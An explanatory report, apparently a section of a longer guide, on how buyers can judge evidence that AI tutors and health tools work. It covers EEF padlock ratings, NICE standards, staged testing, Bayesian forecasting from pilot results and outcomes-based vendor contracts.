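The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) rates how far readers can trust each of its own trials, whether or not the programme worked. Under the rules in EEF (2019), a trial gets three separate scores of zero to five padlocks, for its design, the smallest effect it could reliably detect, and the share of pupils who dropped out. The lowest score becomes the provisional rating, and reviewers can then remove up to two padlocks for other problems, such as selective reporting. To get five padlocks, a trial needs random assignment, the ability to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, and a dropout rate of 10 percent or less.

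Taking the lowest score is a good idea that buyers can borrow, because it stops a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. The Nigerian chatbot pilot used a lottery, which would earn five padlocks for design. But about 43 percent of its students missed the final test, so on this scale it could get no more than one padlock overall. (The EEF itself does not rate pilots or other people's trials.)

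A five-padlock trial can still miss a useful effect. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD has only about a 13 percent chance of detecting one of 0.06 SD, the average in the large school trials described earlier. Staufenberg reports in *Most EEF trials don't tell us anything, say researchers* that 55 percent of 82 EEF trials were inconclusive, at a cost of about £500,000 each. A buyer should not treat an inconclusive trial, even one with five padlocks, as proof that a programme failed.

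### Health technology and government AI

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments and devices to use. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), last updated in 2022, requires more evidence for tools that could do more harm. Software that only saves staff time needs a successful British pilot but no comparative study. Software that treats a condition needs at least one high-quality experiment or a careful comparison without random assignment. NICE also expects the comparison group to receive care that the health service already offers, such as a commonly used treatment. This makes it harder for a product to look effective only because it was compared with no care.

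NICE suggests running an AI tool in "silent mode" on local data before anyone acts on its output. A silent run could have exposed the weakness of Epic's old sepsis model, but it tests only accuracy. NICE points out that an accurate diagnostic test may still not help patients, and that a company may need other studies to link accuracy to patient benefit.

The framework is voluntary, although NICE was still directing companies to it on its *Digital health* page in May 2026. NICE also runs formal assessments. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues) describes one route for products with early evidence and another for products ready for routine use.

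Medical researchers also have checklists for reporting AI studies. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, covering which version of the AI researchers tested, how staff used it and what errors it made. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for small early studies with real patients, and includes items on how easy the tool was to use and whether it changed during the study. Both checklists help readers find a study's faults, but a study can comply with either and still be bad.

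The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, covers AI in public services. It advises evaluators to consider assigning access by lottery before other designs, because software makes it easy to control who gets the tool and when. They should also describe exactly what the comparison group does, name the AI model, and discuss whether the findings will hold at scale and over time.

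An invented example in the guidance shows how easily evaluators can misread a result. Officers with an AI fraud detector reject 2,000 of 20,000 grant applications, and officers without it reject 1,000 of 20,000. The same share of rejected applicants win an appeal in both groups, so the example's conclusion is that the AI did not cause more legitimate applications to be rejected. But the officers with the AI reject twice as many applications, so if 4 percent of rejections are overturned in each group, there are 80 wrongful rejections with the AI and 40 without it.

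| Standard | What it requires | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| ESSA, strong tier | One experiment with a significant benefit, usually 350 people at several sites | A lucky result from a product that showed no benefit in other trials |
| What Works Clearinghouse | Comparable groups, sound tests and checks on dropout | A two-week trial, or a trial of a product that has since changed |
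| EEF, five padlocks | A lottery, low dropout and the ability to detect 0.20 SD | A result that depends on support other schools won't have |
| NICE, treatment software | A high-quality comparative study, a British pilot and a plan to track use | A study that the vendor ran and paid for |
| CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI | A full account of the tool, its users and its errors | A weak study that is honestly described |
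| UK guidance on AI | Early planning, a clear comparison and a named model | Any evaluation, because there is no pass mark |

### What the rules leave out

Most of these rules cover a study's methods, not its funding. The ESSA criteria do not mention funding, even though developers' studies in the clearinghouse tend to report larger effects than independent ones. The EEF avoids this problem by having outsiders evaluate all its trials, as its *A significant issue* explains. A vendor's study lacks this protection unless the buyer asks for an outside evaluation.

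Unpublished trials are a bigger gap. Under the ESSA tiers, significant harm counts against a product but a trial that found no effect does not, so a company that runs ten trials can offer its one success as strong evidence. The 2026 edition of the Magenta Book, the British government's evaluation handbook, sets a stricter expectation for government departments. It calls for "transparency by default", including registering studies in advance where proportionate (UK government (2026) summarises the changes). This applies to the government's own evaluations, not to the studies vendors use in their marketing.

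Evidence standards differ in how they handle new versions of a product. The clearinghouse accepts studies up to 20 years old, so a tutoring program could keep its name and rating after the company replaced the software behind it with a chatbot. NICE asks for studies of the actual product and a plan for reporting changes in performance after updates. The Biotech Review's *Bridging the Evidence Gap* describes a 2025 paper by Bahadori and colleagues that criticises the NICE framework as too static for AI. This criticism is fair when applied to the evidence a company needs at the start, but less fair when applied to what NICE asks for afterwards.

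NICE also has the best rule on usage. Companies must use a pilot or other usage data to estimate what share of the intended users will use the product and how often, and they must agree to report actual use later. If a school district had asked for the same, it might have learned much sooner that its pupils were using an AI reading tutor for two minutes a week.

None of the standards makes a vendor prove that its product works with the staff and budget a buyer will have. The ESSA tiers require the study's students or settings to overlap with the buyer's, but a trial in similar schools may have had a company trainer in every classroom. The EEF warns that its padlock ratings mostly measure whether a result is right for the schools in the trial, and leaves readers to judge whether it applies to their own schools.

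### Building wide use into the first test

In *Will It Scale?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List argue that most trials compare no programme (A) with the programme under the best conditions (B). They propose adding "Option C", the programme under the constraints it will face in wide use. They want researchers to ask before the first trial what conditions might make the idea fail at scale, and then to include those conditions in the experiment.

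List and colleagues could have hired only outstanding teachers for the preschool they set up near Chicago. A programme for thousands of schools could not do that, so the researchers hired the kind of teachers who would normally apply to a district like the preschool's. Some were outstanding, so the study could still show what the curriculum achieved with the best teachers.

Al-Ubaydli and List also describe a smart thermostat that was expected to save a lot of energy but did not do so in wide use, because most customers undid the energy-saving settings. The thermostat worked as designed, but the engineers needed to test it with the settings customers would choose. Such a test might have prompted them to look for ways to keep customers on the efficient settings.

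For an AI tutor, Option C could compare three groups of students: one without the tutor, one with the tutor and weekly visits from the company, and one with the tutor and a single training session for teachers. If the tutor works only when the company visits, the school knows it needs to pay for the visits or find a substitute. If the tutor fails in both groups that use it, more support of the same kind is unlikely to help. Bold and colleagues' trial in Kenya had a similar design, with a charity running the programme in some schools and the government running it in others.

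This design costs more. Suppose the tutor adds 0.20 SD with the visits and 0.05 SD without them. A simple trial of the tutor with visits needs about 780 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its effect. Detecting the difference between the two versions takes about 700 students in each of three groups, or 2,100 in all, and more if the lottery assigns whole classes. Al-Ubaydli and List acknowledge the cost and worry that expensive trials will favour famous professors at elite universities. The extra cost is almost certainly worthwhile for a national contract, but it may not be for a cheap tool that a school can easily drop.

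Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit that tests programmes in poorer countries, turned similar ideas into a checklist in March 2026. *A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations* covers six things to settle before a trial: which parts of the programme are essential, whether the monitoring is cheap enough to continue, how costs will change, whether the participants are typical, whether the delivery is realistic, and whether the programme affects people outside it.

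Evaluators often hire the best candidates they can find for a trial. IPA suggests instead identifying candidates who would qualify under the full programme's hiring rules, then choosing trial staff from that pool by lottery. A vendor could choose the trainers it sends to schools in the same way.

Finding the essential parts of a programme can also keep a buyer from cutting them to save money. In Liberia, a school farming programme improved learning only when it involved parents, which had looked optional. The equivalent for an AI tutor might be adult supervision. If a trial gives some classes supervision and others none, the buyer will know whether it is optional before deciding what to cut.

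IPA wrote its checklist for all kinds of programmes. The checklist has no item for a product that changes during the trial, so buyers of AI need to add one.

### From model to outcome in stages

AI developers need results long before a full trial can finish, so several groups recommend testing in stages. The Agency Fund, a non-profit funder, and the Center for Global Development have promoted a four-level version. Developers first check whether the model gives good answers, then whether the product built on it works, then whether people use it and change what they do, and finally whether their lives or test scores improve. The British guidance similarly recommends technical checks, then small trials, a larger pilot and full use, with an evaluation at each step.

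The trials described earlier show why each stage matters. Google's tutoring model made very few factual errors, but even perfect answers do little for students who, like those in Tennessee, rarely ask for help. In Kenya, better clinical decisions did not detectably improve patients' recovery.

Testing in stages saves money, because a developer can fix or drop a tool that nobody uses before paying for a large trial. But a vendor may present success at an early stage as proof of the final benefit. If teachers rate 95 percent of a tool's answers as helpful, that is a good reason to run the next test, but the rating doesn't measure how much students will learn.

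### The case against waiting for long trials

AI products can change within months, while large trials take years. If buyers insist on such trials, they will favour old products, because only those have existed long enough for a trial to finish. Students and patients who could have benefited from a much better tool released last month will go without it, and small companies may run out of money before they can prove their products work.

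The model behind Google's tutor changed during a nine-week trial in Sierra Leone, and METR had to redesign its trials of programming tools because developers no longer wanted to work without them. The US Department of Education has criticised federal research as "slow, siloed, and disconnected from classroom realities". But Cara Jackson, a researcher who contributed to the February 2026 report, told Chalkbeat that too much emphasis on speed could lead to more correlational studies, and she doesn't want to help vendors make misleading claims.

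The objection is also overstated, because existing standards leave buyers considerable freedom. Schools can spend most federal money on products in the lowest ESSA tier, the NICE framework is voluntary, and buyers can try a promising tool on a short contract. It is harder to decide whether to make a large, long-term commitment to a product without good evidence, but there are faster ways to get that evidence than starting a three-year trial from scratch each time.

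Researchers can test the parts of a program that change least. A school might replace its chatbot every year but keep the same timetable, supervision and teacher training. A trial of whether supervised sessions beat unsupervised ones will stay useful through several changes of model, and so will a trial of whether a tutor should step in after a mistake or wait for the student to ask.

They should also record the product's exact version, its settings, and any changes made during the trial. This takes very little effort, and without this record nobody can tell later whether a result applies to the current product.

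After a major update, the company can run a short comparison by randomly giving half its users the new version and half the old one. With 10,000 students in each group, the comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 SD. If an earlier trial found that the old version added 0.10 SD, and the comparison finds that the new one does 0.03 SD better on the same test, 0.13 SD is a reasonable estimate for the new version. A short comparison can't replace the earlier trial because it shows only which version is better, and both could be useless. It also can't show whether the extra gain lasts.

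Buyers can test a tool with a staggered roll-out, in which everyone gets it but a lottery decides who gets it first. A district with 60 schools could start with 20 and compare them with the other 40 for a term. This is often fairer than letting the keenest schools go first, and it hardly delays anyone. The comparison ends once every school has the tool, so it can't measure effects that take years to appear. The British guidance also suggests a version for small offices, in which staff use the AI on randomly chosen days, but it warns that switching back and forth could confuse them and change how they work.

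Reviewers can keep up with new studies by maintaining living reviews, like the one by Strohmaier and colleagues on AI and mathematics. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and a partner have described how the What Works Clearinghouse could do this. According to its *Study Review Protocol* (2025), the clearinghouse has also begun to pilot AI tools in its own reviews, which may make frequent updates easier. But if the trials in a living review are out of date, the review will be too.

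### When should an old failure stop counting?

Vendors often dismiss a disappointing trial because it tested last year's model, and they are sometimes right. If the old tool failed because it gave wrong answers, couldn't read handwriting or responded too slowly, a newer model may have fixed the problem. METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers in early 2025 is weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026, partly because METR's later work points the other way. A vendor can make this argument much more convincing by running the new model on the cases where the old one failed and publishing the results.

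If an older AI tool failed in a trial because people didn't use it, that result should keep most of its weight when judging a newer version. Suppose 5 percent of students use a tutor and it raises their scores by 0.20 SD, while the rest gain nothing. The average gain is 0.01 SD. A new model that is twice as good for those who use it raises the average gain to only 0.02 SD. Getting half the students to use the old model would raise it to 0.10 SD. For the AI reading tutors that pupils barely used, a vendor therefore needs to show that pupils now use the product more, because better answers alone would barely raise the average.

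A better model can sometimes make a human problem worse. The Turkish students who relied on an ordinary chatbot during maths practice did worse when they had to work without it, and a more accurate chatbot would give such students even less reason to think for themselves.

Successful trials can go out of date too. Updates can make a product worse for some users, and the alternative may have improved. An AI tutor that beat a textbook in 2023 may add very little in 2026 for students who already have a free chatbot on their phones. A buyer who dismisses a failed trial because the model has changed should be equally willing to question a successful trial from the same year.

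## What standard should a claim of AI benefit meet?

The official standards are for rating studies, but the evidence a buyer needs also depends on the decision. A teacher who tries a quiz generator for a month risks a few dull lessons, while a ministry that puts an AI tutor into every school risks years of spending and much of children's time. Under the standard proposed here, a buyer needs more evidence for decisions that cost more, reach more people and are harder to reverse. The cut-offs are judgements, and a buyer with good reasons could move them.

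| | Trying a tool | Buying for one organisation | Adopting nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A pilot with pass marks fixed beforehand | One randomised trial in a similar setting, or the buyer's own staggered roll-out | A large randomised trial with the staff and budget the programme will have, then a roll-out in random order |
| Comparison | Current practice, for accuracy; none needed for use | What the organisation does now | What people do now, and the cheapest serious alternative |
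| Outcome | Use, errors, staff time | An outside measure of the final result | The final result, harms, and effects on groups named in advance |
| Duration | 6 to 12 weeks | A school year, or about six months at work | A year or more, with a follow-up a year later |
| Independence | The buyer sees the usage records | Outsiders measure the outcome and may publish it | The maker controls neither funding, data, analysis nor publication |
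| Disclosure | Version, known faults, list of trials | The six documents listed below | The same documents in public, with data open to other researchers |

Price alone is a poor guide to which column applies. A school can drop a chatbot in an afternoon, but a hospital that has let its second radiologists go can't quickly hire them back, and a cheap triage tool can kill someone. Buyers should move one column to the right when a decision would be hard to reverse or could cause serious harm. For public services, the UK government similarly recommends more evaluation where a project is uncertain or could do harm, and it expects many AI projects to need more evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size.

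In the middle column, the vendor may pay for the trial, because many buyers would otherwise have no trial to read. A large district could also run its own, since detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes about 1,570 students per group. A national trial should be able to detect 0.05 SD, which takes more than 6,000 students per group. For an AI tutor, the cheapest serious alternative is often the same practice software without AI, which is the comparison in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*.

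### Ten questions about any claim

| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Compared with what? | The Nigerian pilot compared 18 extra hours of English with none |
| Does the result count everyone offered the tool? | Dropping light users made a useless tutor appear to add 0.50 SD |
| How wide is the interval? | With 50 students per group, a gain below 0.39 SD can't reach significance |
| What other trials and outcomes were there? | Nudges in journals had six times the effect of nudges in complete government records |
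| Who wrote the test? | Within the same studies, gains were nearly half an SD larger on developer-made tests |
| Could people use the tool during the test? | Turkish students did better with a chatbot in practice and worse without it in the test |
| Is this the result the buyer wants, or a step towards it? | Coding tools multiplied lines of code by 17 and releases by 1.3 |
| Did the benefit last? | Two years after Colombia's home visits ended, researchers found no effect |
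| Who delivered it? | Kenyan contract teachers raised scores when a charity hired them, but not when the ministry did |
| Who could have stopped publication? | Developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large as independent ones |

Few claims will have good answers to all ten questions. The most serious faults are an unfair comparison, results that leave out light users, and unpublished trials, because any of these can make a useless tool look good. Most of the other faults exaggerate a benefit that may well exist.

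### What to request from the vendor

A vendor with a serious research programme should already have these six documents:

- the public registration of each trial, with its analysis plan
- a list of every trial the company has started, including any it stopped or never published
- a count of the people who entered each trial, left it or were excluded, by group and with reasons
- the distribution of use, meaning the share of people at each level and not just the average
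- the product version and settings in each trial, and the changes since then
- the part of the evaluator's contract that covers who may publish, and whether the company can delay or edit the results

The Khanmigo trial is a good example of how to report exclusions. Oreopoulos and Low started with 20 schools and explain why two are missing from the results. One had moved students between grades against the lottery, and the other had too few staff to run the sessions. When they put the first school back, using an estimate of where its students belonged, the effect per term rose from 0.040 to 0.043 SD, so excluding it made little difference.

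An average is not enough to describe use. In the same trial, students in the Khanmigo grades averaged 1.7 conversations a week with the tutor, but in a typical week about half of those who practised had none.

A young company may not have run any trials, and that shouldn't stop a school from trying the product for a term. A company that won't say how many trials it has run is more worrying.

### Turning a pilot result into a forecast

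Suppose a pilot with 50 students in each group finds that an AI tutor raises scores by 0.40 standard deviations (SD), with a standard error of 0.20. A forecast of the tutor's effect should also use a prior, which is the effect we would expect based on large trials of similar products. In this example, the prior is 0.05 SD with a spread of 0.10, meaning that about two thirds of similar products have true effects between −0.05 and 0.15 SD.

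The forecast is a weighted average of the two. Each weight is one divided by the variance, which is the square of the standard error or spread, so the more certain number counts for more:

forecast = (pilot result × pilot weight + prior × prior weight) ÷ (pilot weight + prior weight)

The pilot's weight is 1 ÷ 0.20² = 25, and the prior's is 1 ÷ 0.10² = 100. The forecast is (0.40 × 25 + 0.05 × 100) ÷ 125 = 0.12 SD. Its uncertainty is √(1 ÷ 125) = 0.09 SD, which gives a 95 percent range from −0.06 to 0.30. On these assumptions, the tutor has about a 91 percent chance of having a positive effect and about a 0.1 percent chance of having an effect as large as the pilot's 0.40 SD.

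The prior here is illustrative, but it draws on evidence from school trials. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found an average effect of 0.06 SD across 141 large trials, or 0.04 SD when more precise trials were given more weight. They estimate that 68 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. With a typical standard error of 0.06 SD, that implies a spread in true effects of about 0.09 SD. But the trials covered school programmes of every kind, all tested before today's chatbots existed, so another buyer could defend a different prior.

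| Prior | Spread | Forecast from the same pilot | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 0.10 | 0.12 SD | −0.06 to 0.30 |
| 0.10 SD | 0.10 | 0.16 SD | −0.02 to 0.34 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.05 | 0.07 SD | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.20 | 0.23 SD | −0.05 to 0.50 |

The spread matters at least as much as the average, and it must describe how much true effects differ between products. A buyer could easily use the standard error of the average by mistake, which is only about 0.01 SD in those 141 trials. The forecast would then be 0.05 SD almost regardless of the pilot's result.

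A large enough trial can overcome a sceptical prior. If 800 students in each group had shown the same gain of 0.40 SD, the standard error would be 0.05 and the forecast would be 0.33 SD. The formula leaves the result of the whole Khanmigo trial at 0.06 SD.

Where no comparable trials exist, a buyer can ask several experienced people for a forecast before showing them the pilot. *Replicability & Generalisability* (Bettle, 2023), a guide for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, mentions prediction markets that correctly predicted the results of 75 percent of 24 attempts to repeat psychology studies. However, participants were less willing to predict the size of effects, which a buyer needs to form a prior.

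### Who already does this

The charity evaluator GiveWell applied the same reasoning to a Kenyan trial, which found that giving children deworming pills raised their later income by about 10 percent. Before seeing the trial, GiveWell thought an effect of around 1 percent was plausible. Its best guess afterward was 1.4 percent, only about 4 percent of the way from the prior to the trial result. The prior was very strong, and anyone who thinks 1 percent was too low will disagree with the answer.

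Companies that run many experiments can estimate the prior from their own records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this to correct its product tests for the winner's curse. A large vendor of learning software could do the same before it quotes a number to schools.

*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) estimates from 23,747 medical trial results in Cochrane's database that a result that just reaches significance overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7 on average. The pilot in the example just reaches significance, and dividing its effect of 0.40 SD by 1.7 gives 0.24 SD. Bettle would multiply a typical trial result by 0.5 to 0.6, which gives 0.20 to 0.24 SD. Both adjustments give more than 0.12 SD because they come from fields where large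 effects are more common than in big school trials.

### What the formula can't repair

The formula adjusts only for random error in the pilot's result. With the first prior, it reduces the Nigerian pilot's gain on the schools' own exam from 0.21 SD (standard error 0.07) to 0.16 SD. That forecast still includes the effect of the extra lesson time.

The forecast of 0.12 SD also assumes that the buyer has seen every pilot. Suppose the vendor ran ten pilots of the same size, and the best found an effect of 0.40 SD while the other nine averaged 0.06 SD. The average of all ten is 0.094 SD, with a standard error of 0.063 SD, and the forecast falls to 0.08 SD.

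Because the prior is a bell curve, it heavily discounts rare successes. One of the 141 school trials reported an effect of 0.74 SD, which would be practically impossible under a bell curve with a spread of 0.10. If a buyer has good reason to think a tool is exceptional, a second, larger trial is sensible.

### Discounting twice for the same fault

A sceptical buyer can easily adjust a pilot result down too far. Starting from 0.40 SD, the buyer might divide by 1.7 for the winner's curse, divide by 1.7 again because the vendor ran the study, halve the result because the developer made the test, and keep a quarter of what is left to allow for wide use. The buyer would then expect a tool with an encouraging pilot to have an effect of only 0.02 SD, a third of the average in large school trials.

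Those corrections overlap, because unpublished failures contribute to the winner's curse, to vendors' better results and to the drop between pilots and wide use. The example's prior comes from trials with outside evaluators and tests that didn't match the programme too closely, so averaging with it already makes much of the needed correction. The charity analysts SoGive cite double-counting as one reason not to multiply a long series of rough adjustments.

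If the pilot still has a fault that the prior doesn't cover, the buyer can increase the pilot's standard error instead of reducing its estimated effect. Suppose the pilot schools were unusual enough that their true effect might easily differ from the buyer's by 0.15 SD. Adding the variances raises the standard error from 0.20 to √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25, and the forecast falls from 0.12 to 0.10 SD.

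The opposite mistake is to assume that one discount corrects for every fault. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* argued that the income gains from deworming shrink over time and that GiveWell's model did not include this. GiveWell's staff replied in part that they had already applied a conservative discount. But a discount for doubt about whether an effect is real may not account for how fast the effect fades. A buyer can avoid both mistakes by writing down each fault once, next to the number that corrects for it.

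### Adjusting for use and cost

The forecast of 0.12 SD assumes as much use as in the pilot and in the trials behind the prior. If the buyer expects half as much use, and gains are proportional to use, the forecast falls to 0.06 SD. But large trials usually count many people who barely used the product, so the prior may already allow for low use. In that case the buyer should halve only the pilot's result and standard error, to 0.20 and 0.10, before averaging. The forecast then stays at about 0.12 SD, because halving the standard error gives the smaller result four times as much weight relative to the prior.

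A district can forecast its own gain more easily when a trial reports the gain per hour. In the Khanmigo trial, an hour of practice raised scores by 0.0072 SD, so a district that expects six hours a year should forecast about 0.04 SD. The standard error of the hourly gain is 0.0040 SD, so the true gain could be close to zero or twice the estimate.

Khanmigo's gain of 0.06 SD for $15 is 0.4 SD per $100 if the district already pays the adults who run the sessions. If the district had to spend another $60 per student on supervision, the gain would be 0.08 SD per $100. Chicago's intensive tutoring produced 0.23 SD for more than $2,500, which is less than 0.01 SD per $100. The software provides a much larger gain per dollar, but a student who is two years behind may need the larger total gain from tutoring, so a buyer should consider both measures.

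### Four claims compared

| | Nigerian pilot | Khanmigo trial | Swedish mammography | "95 percent of pilots fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | No extra lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Two radiologists | None |
| Who counts | Everyone offered it who took the test (57 percent did) | All students in the chosen grades with test scores, including leavers | About 106,000 women in a lottery | Includes firms that never ran a pilot |
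| Outcome | The study's test and the schools' exam | Outside maths test; state test still to come | Cancers found at and between screenings | Regular use, or a measurable return |
| Result and interval | English: 0.24 SD (0.10 to 0.37) | 0.06 SD (−0.01 to 0.13) | 12 percent fewer between screenings (35 percent fewer to 18 percent more) | 5 percent succeed (1 to 16, if 52 random firms) |
| Duration | Six weeks | Two school years | One screening round and the gap after it | About six months |
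| Independence | No stake in Copilot | University-led, with outside funding | Public and charity funding | Authors' group develops AI infrastructure |
| Disclosure | Package for repeating the analysis | Registered, exclusions explained | Interim and full results published | Outsiders couldn't reconstruct the figure |
| Decision it supports | Trying it, and a larger trial | Buying it where staffed sessions exist | Staged adoption where two radiologists read each scan | None |

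The Nigerian pilot is more open than most vendor trials. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) released *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* some months after the paper, so outsiders can check the calculations.

In the Khanmigo comparison, learning gains were similar to those that Khan Academy's exercises produce without the AI, and somewhat better than those in the usual sessions. LA School Report wrote that gains were about the same as if students had not used the program, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that the sessions achieved nothing. Khan suggests reading his figure of 0.14 SD as the benefit over rival software, but that is only partly right, because four of the 18 schools used no software in their usual sessions and ten mixed it with other teaching.

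### When a small pilot is enough

Thirty students are enough to test whether people will use a tool. If 3 of the 30 reach the recommended minutes of use, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of students who would do so runs from about 2 to 27 percent. The buyer can then reject the claim that most students will use the tool that much, at least with that amount of support.

A few people can also be enough if they do many tasks that somebody can check. Suppose ten clerks answer 2,000 letters, using AI for a randomly chosen half. If 10 percent of the replies written without AI contain an error and 6 percent of those written with it do, the difference is more than three standard errors. Another office might get a different result, but a manager deciding only for those ten clerks doesn't need a larger trial.

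Lortie-Forgues told Schools Week that funders should test ideas on a much smaller scale before paying for a large trial. The British government's Magenta Book now has an annex on adapting a programme step by step before measuring its full impact, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*. If such early tests screen tools on test scores instead of use, errors and workload, a tutor that really raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations will appear to lower them in 31 percent of pilots with 50 students per group.

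### Can small buyers and new companies meet the standard?

A district with 100 students in the relevant grade can't run a useful trial alone, because its standard error would be about 0.20 SD. If forty such districts agreed on one product, one test and one lottery, they would have 4,000 students and a standard error of about 0.03 SD. The Education Endowment Foundation spends about £500,000 on a trial, which would be £12,500 per district. A state agency could organise the trial and might well pay for it. For a national programme with a million students, the same trial would cost about 50 pence per student.

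A staggered roll-out is cheaper still, but it needs a buyer who hasn't yet given everyone the tool. If everyone already has it, the UK government suggests letting them keep it and giving training or reminders to a randomly chosen group. If this encouragement raises use from 20 to 50 percent, it changes what only 30 percent of people do, so the trial needs about eleven times as many people as one in which a lottery fully determines who uses the tool.

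New companies can fairly object to the middle column, since they can't show a year-long trial of a product that is six months old. They can start in the first column, which requires no evidence of benefit, and a buyer who likes the pilot can provide schools for a proper trial. Public funders could pay for more of these first trials. Older products should have to meet the same standard, because otherwise the standard will mainly protect companies that sold their software before anyone asked for evidence.

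### The cost of saying no

Rejecting a tool that works also does harm. A buyer who accepts only statistically significant gains from pilots with 50 students per group would reject an AI tutor with a true effect of 0.10 SD about 93 percent of the time. The buyer can avoid this by weighing the forecast gain against the cost. A forecast gain of 0.12 SD for $15 per student can justify a one-year purchase even if the forecast range includes zero, provided that the school can stop using the tool.

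Buyers should also be careful with trials that find no difference. The Education Endowment Foundation's *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* notes that the foundation's trials usually compare a programme with what schools already do, so finding no effect "could mean that both worked equally well". If the confidence interval is narrow, the school can choose whichever is cheaper or easier. A health service that insisted on proof of fewer cancers between screenings would have given up the 44 percent cut in reading work found in the Swedish trial.

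Waiting for stronger evidence is easier to justify when a tool could do serious harm. A one-year delay loses one year of benefit, but a bad diagnostic tool used in every hospital could injure people for much longer before anyone noticed.

### Paying for results

A buyer can share the remaining risk with the vendor through an outcomes-based contract, in which part of the price depends on whether students use the product and reach agreed goals. The sums could be large. *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?* (Klein, 2026) reports that contracted services take about 11 percent of American school districts' budgets. Michigan now requires such contracts for a $50 million online tutoring fund. KQED quotes an administrator who has worked with two outcomes-based contracts in Duval County, Florida. She advises making at least 40 percent of the payment conditional, and she raised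 the share to half in her second contract.

According to the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026), the number of completed contracts grew from 5 to 46, and vendors achieved 56 percent of the agreed outcomes, up from 50 percent. The centre promotes these contracts. The 56 percent figure has no comparison group, and some of the students would have reached their goals anyway.

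The fullest study, also sponsored by the centre, is by Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation WestEd. They examined eight districts, comparing students who scored just low enough to qualify for a programme with students who scored slightly too high. This comparison was possible for only four of ten programmes, according to FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors’ Pay Depends on Student Results?*, partly because schools had filled empty places with students who weren't supposed to get help. Three of the four showed gains. One was an AI reading program that raised the share of second graders reaching proficiency by 28 percentage points but did nothing for older pupils. A result found in only one age group needs to be repeated before a district relies on it.

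The study can't show that the contracts caused any of this. Each district also received about $80,000 worth of coaching, which may have improved attendance by itself. Spending was about the same as under ordinary contracts, and some vendors lost money. The contracts do seem to be associated with much better use. Digital Promise's *New Report* (2026) says that in the first group of districts to try them with software, between 50 and 95 percent of students reached the recommended amount of use. K-12 Dive reports that a district committee in Fresno, California, meets the maker of i-Ready every week to discuss what is working, though a district could hold such meetings under any contract.

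### Writing the contract

Paying for raw growth can be very expensive. Suppose 50 of 100 students would reach their growth target without an AI tutor and 56 reach it with one. A contract that pays $200 for each success costs $11,200, or nearly $1,900 for each of the six extra successes. Students chosen for their low scores also tend to score higher next time even without help. A better contract pays for the difference in growth between schools assigned by lottery to the first wave of a roll-out and those assigned to the second.

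That only works if the contract covers enough students. Suppose the vendor earns a bonus when the measured gain is above 0.10 SD.

| Students per group | Chance that a useless tool earns the bonus | Chance that a tool worth 0.20 SD misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 31% |
| 800 | 2% | 2% |

For a small contract, it is fairer to tie payment to use and support, and to rely on larger trials for evidence of learning.

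The vendor can't control everything either. One told the WestEd researchers that vendors carry "an outsized share of the risk", because a district can lose a trained teacher or fail to send students to sessions. In one district, a programme planned for 25 weeks ran for two months. *Exploring the Potential of Outcomes-Based Contracting*, an interview study by Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb, also found that vendors worried about financial risk. A fair contract has a basic payment that covers set-up costs, and it states how many sessions the school must hold and who must supervise them. According to Digital Promise, new companies find these contracts especially hard because they can't agree on a goal without data on how much learning a given amount of use produces.

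The district and the vendor should agree in advance on a test that neither of them wrote. Digital Promise found that many districts struggled to choose a test and set a fair price. Payment should depend on the results of every student the district meant to include, or the vendor will gain when weaker students drop out. The district should own the usage records and be free to publish the results.

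Buyers who can't do any of this can more simply make renewal conditional on results. A school can sign for one year and write down in advance what would justify a second, such as half the students reaching the agreed weekly use by the eighth week and no serious errors. If the vendor replaces the underlying model during that year, the school should be able to repeat the error checks and leave without a penalty if the new version fails.
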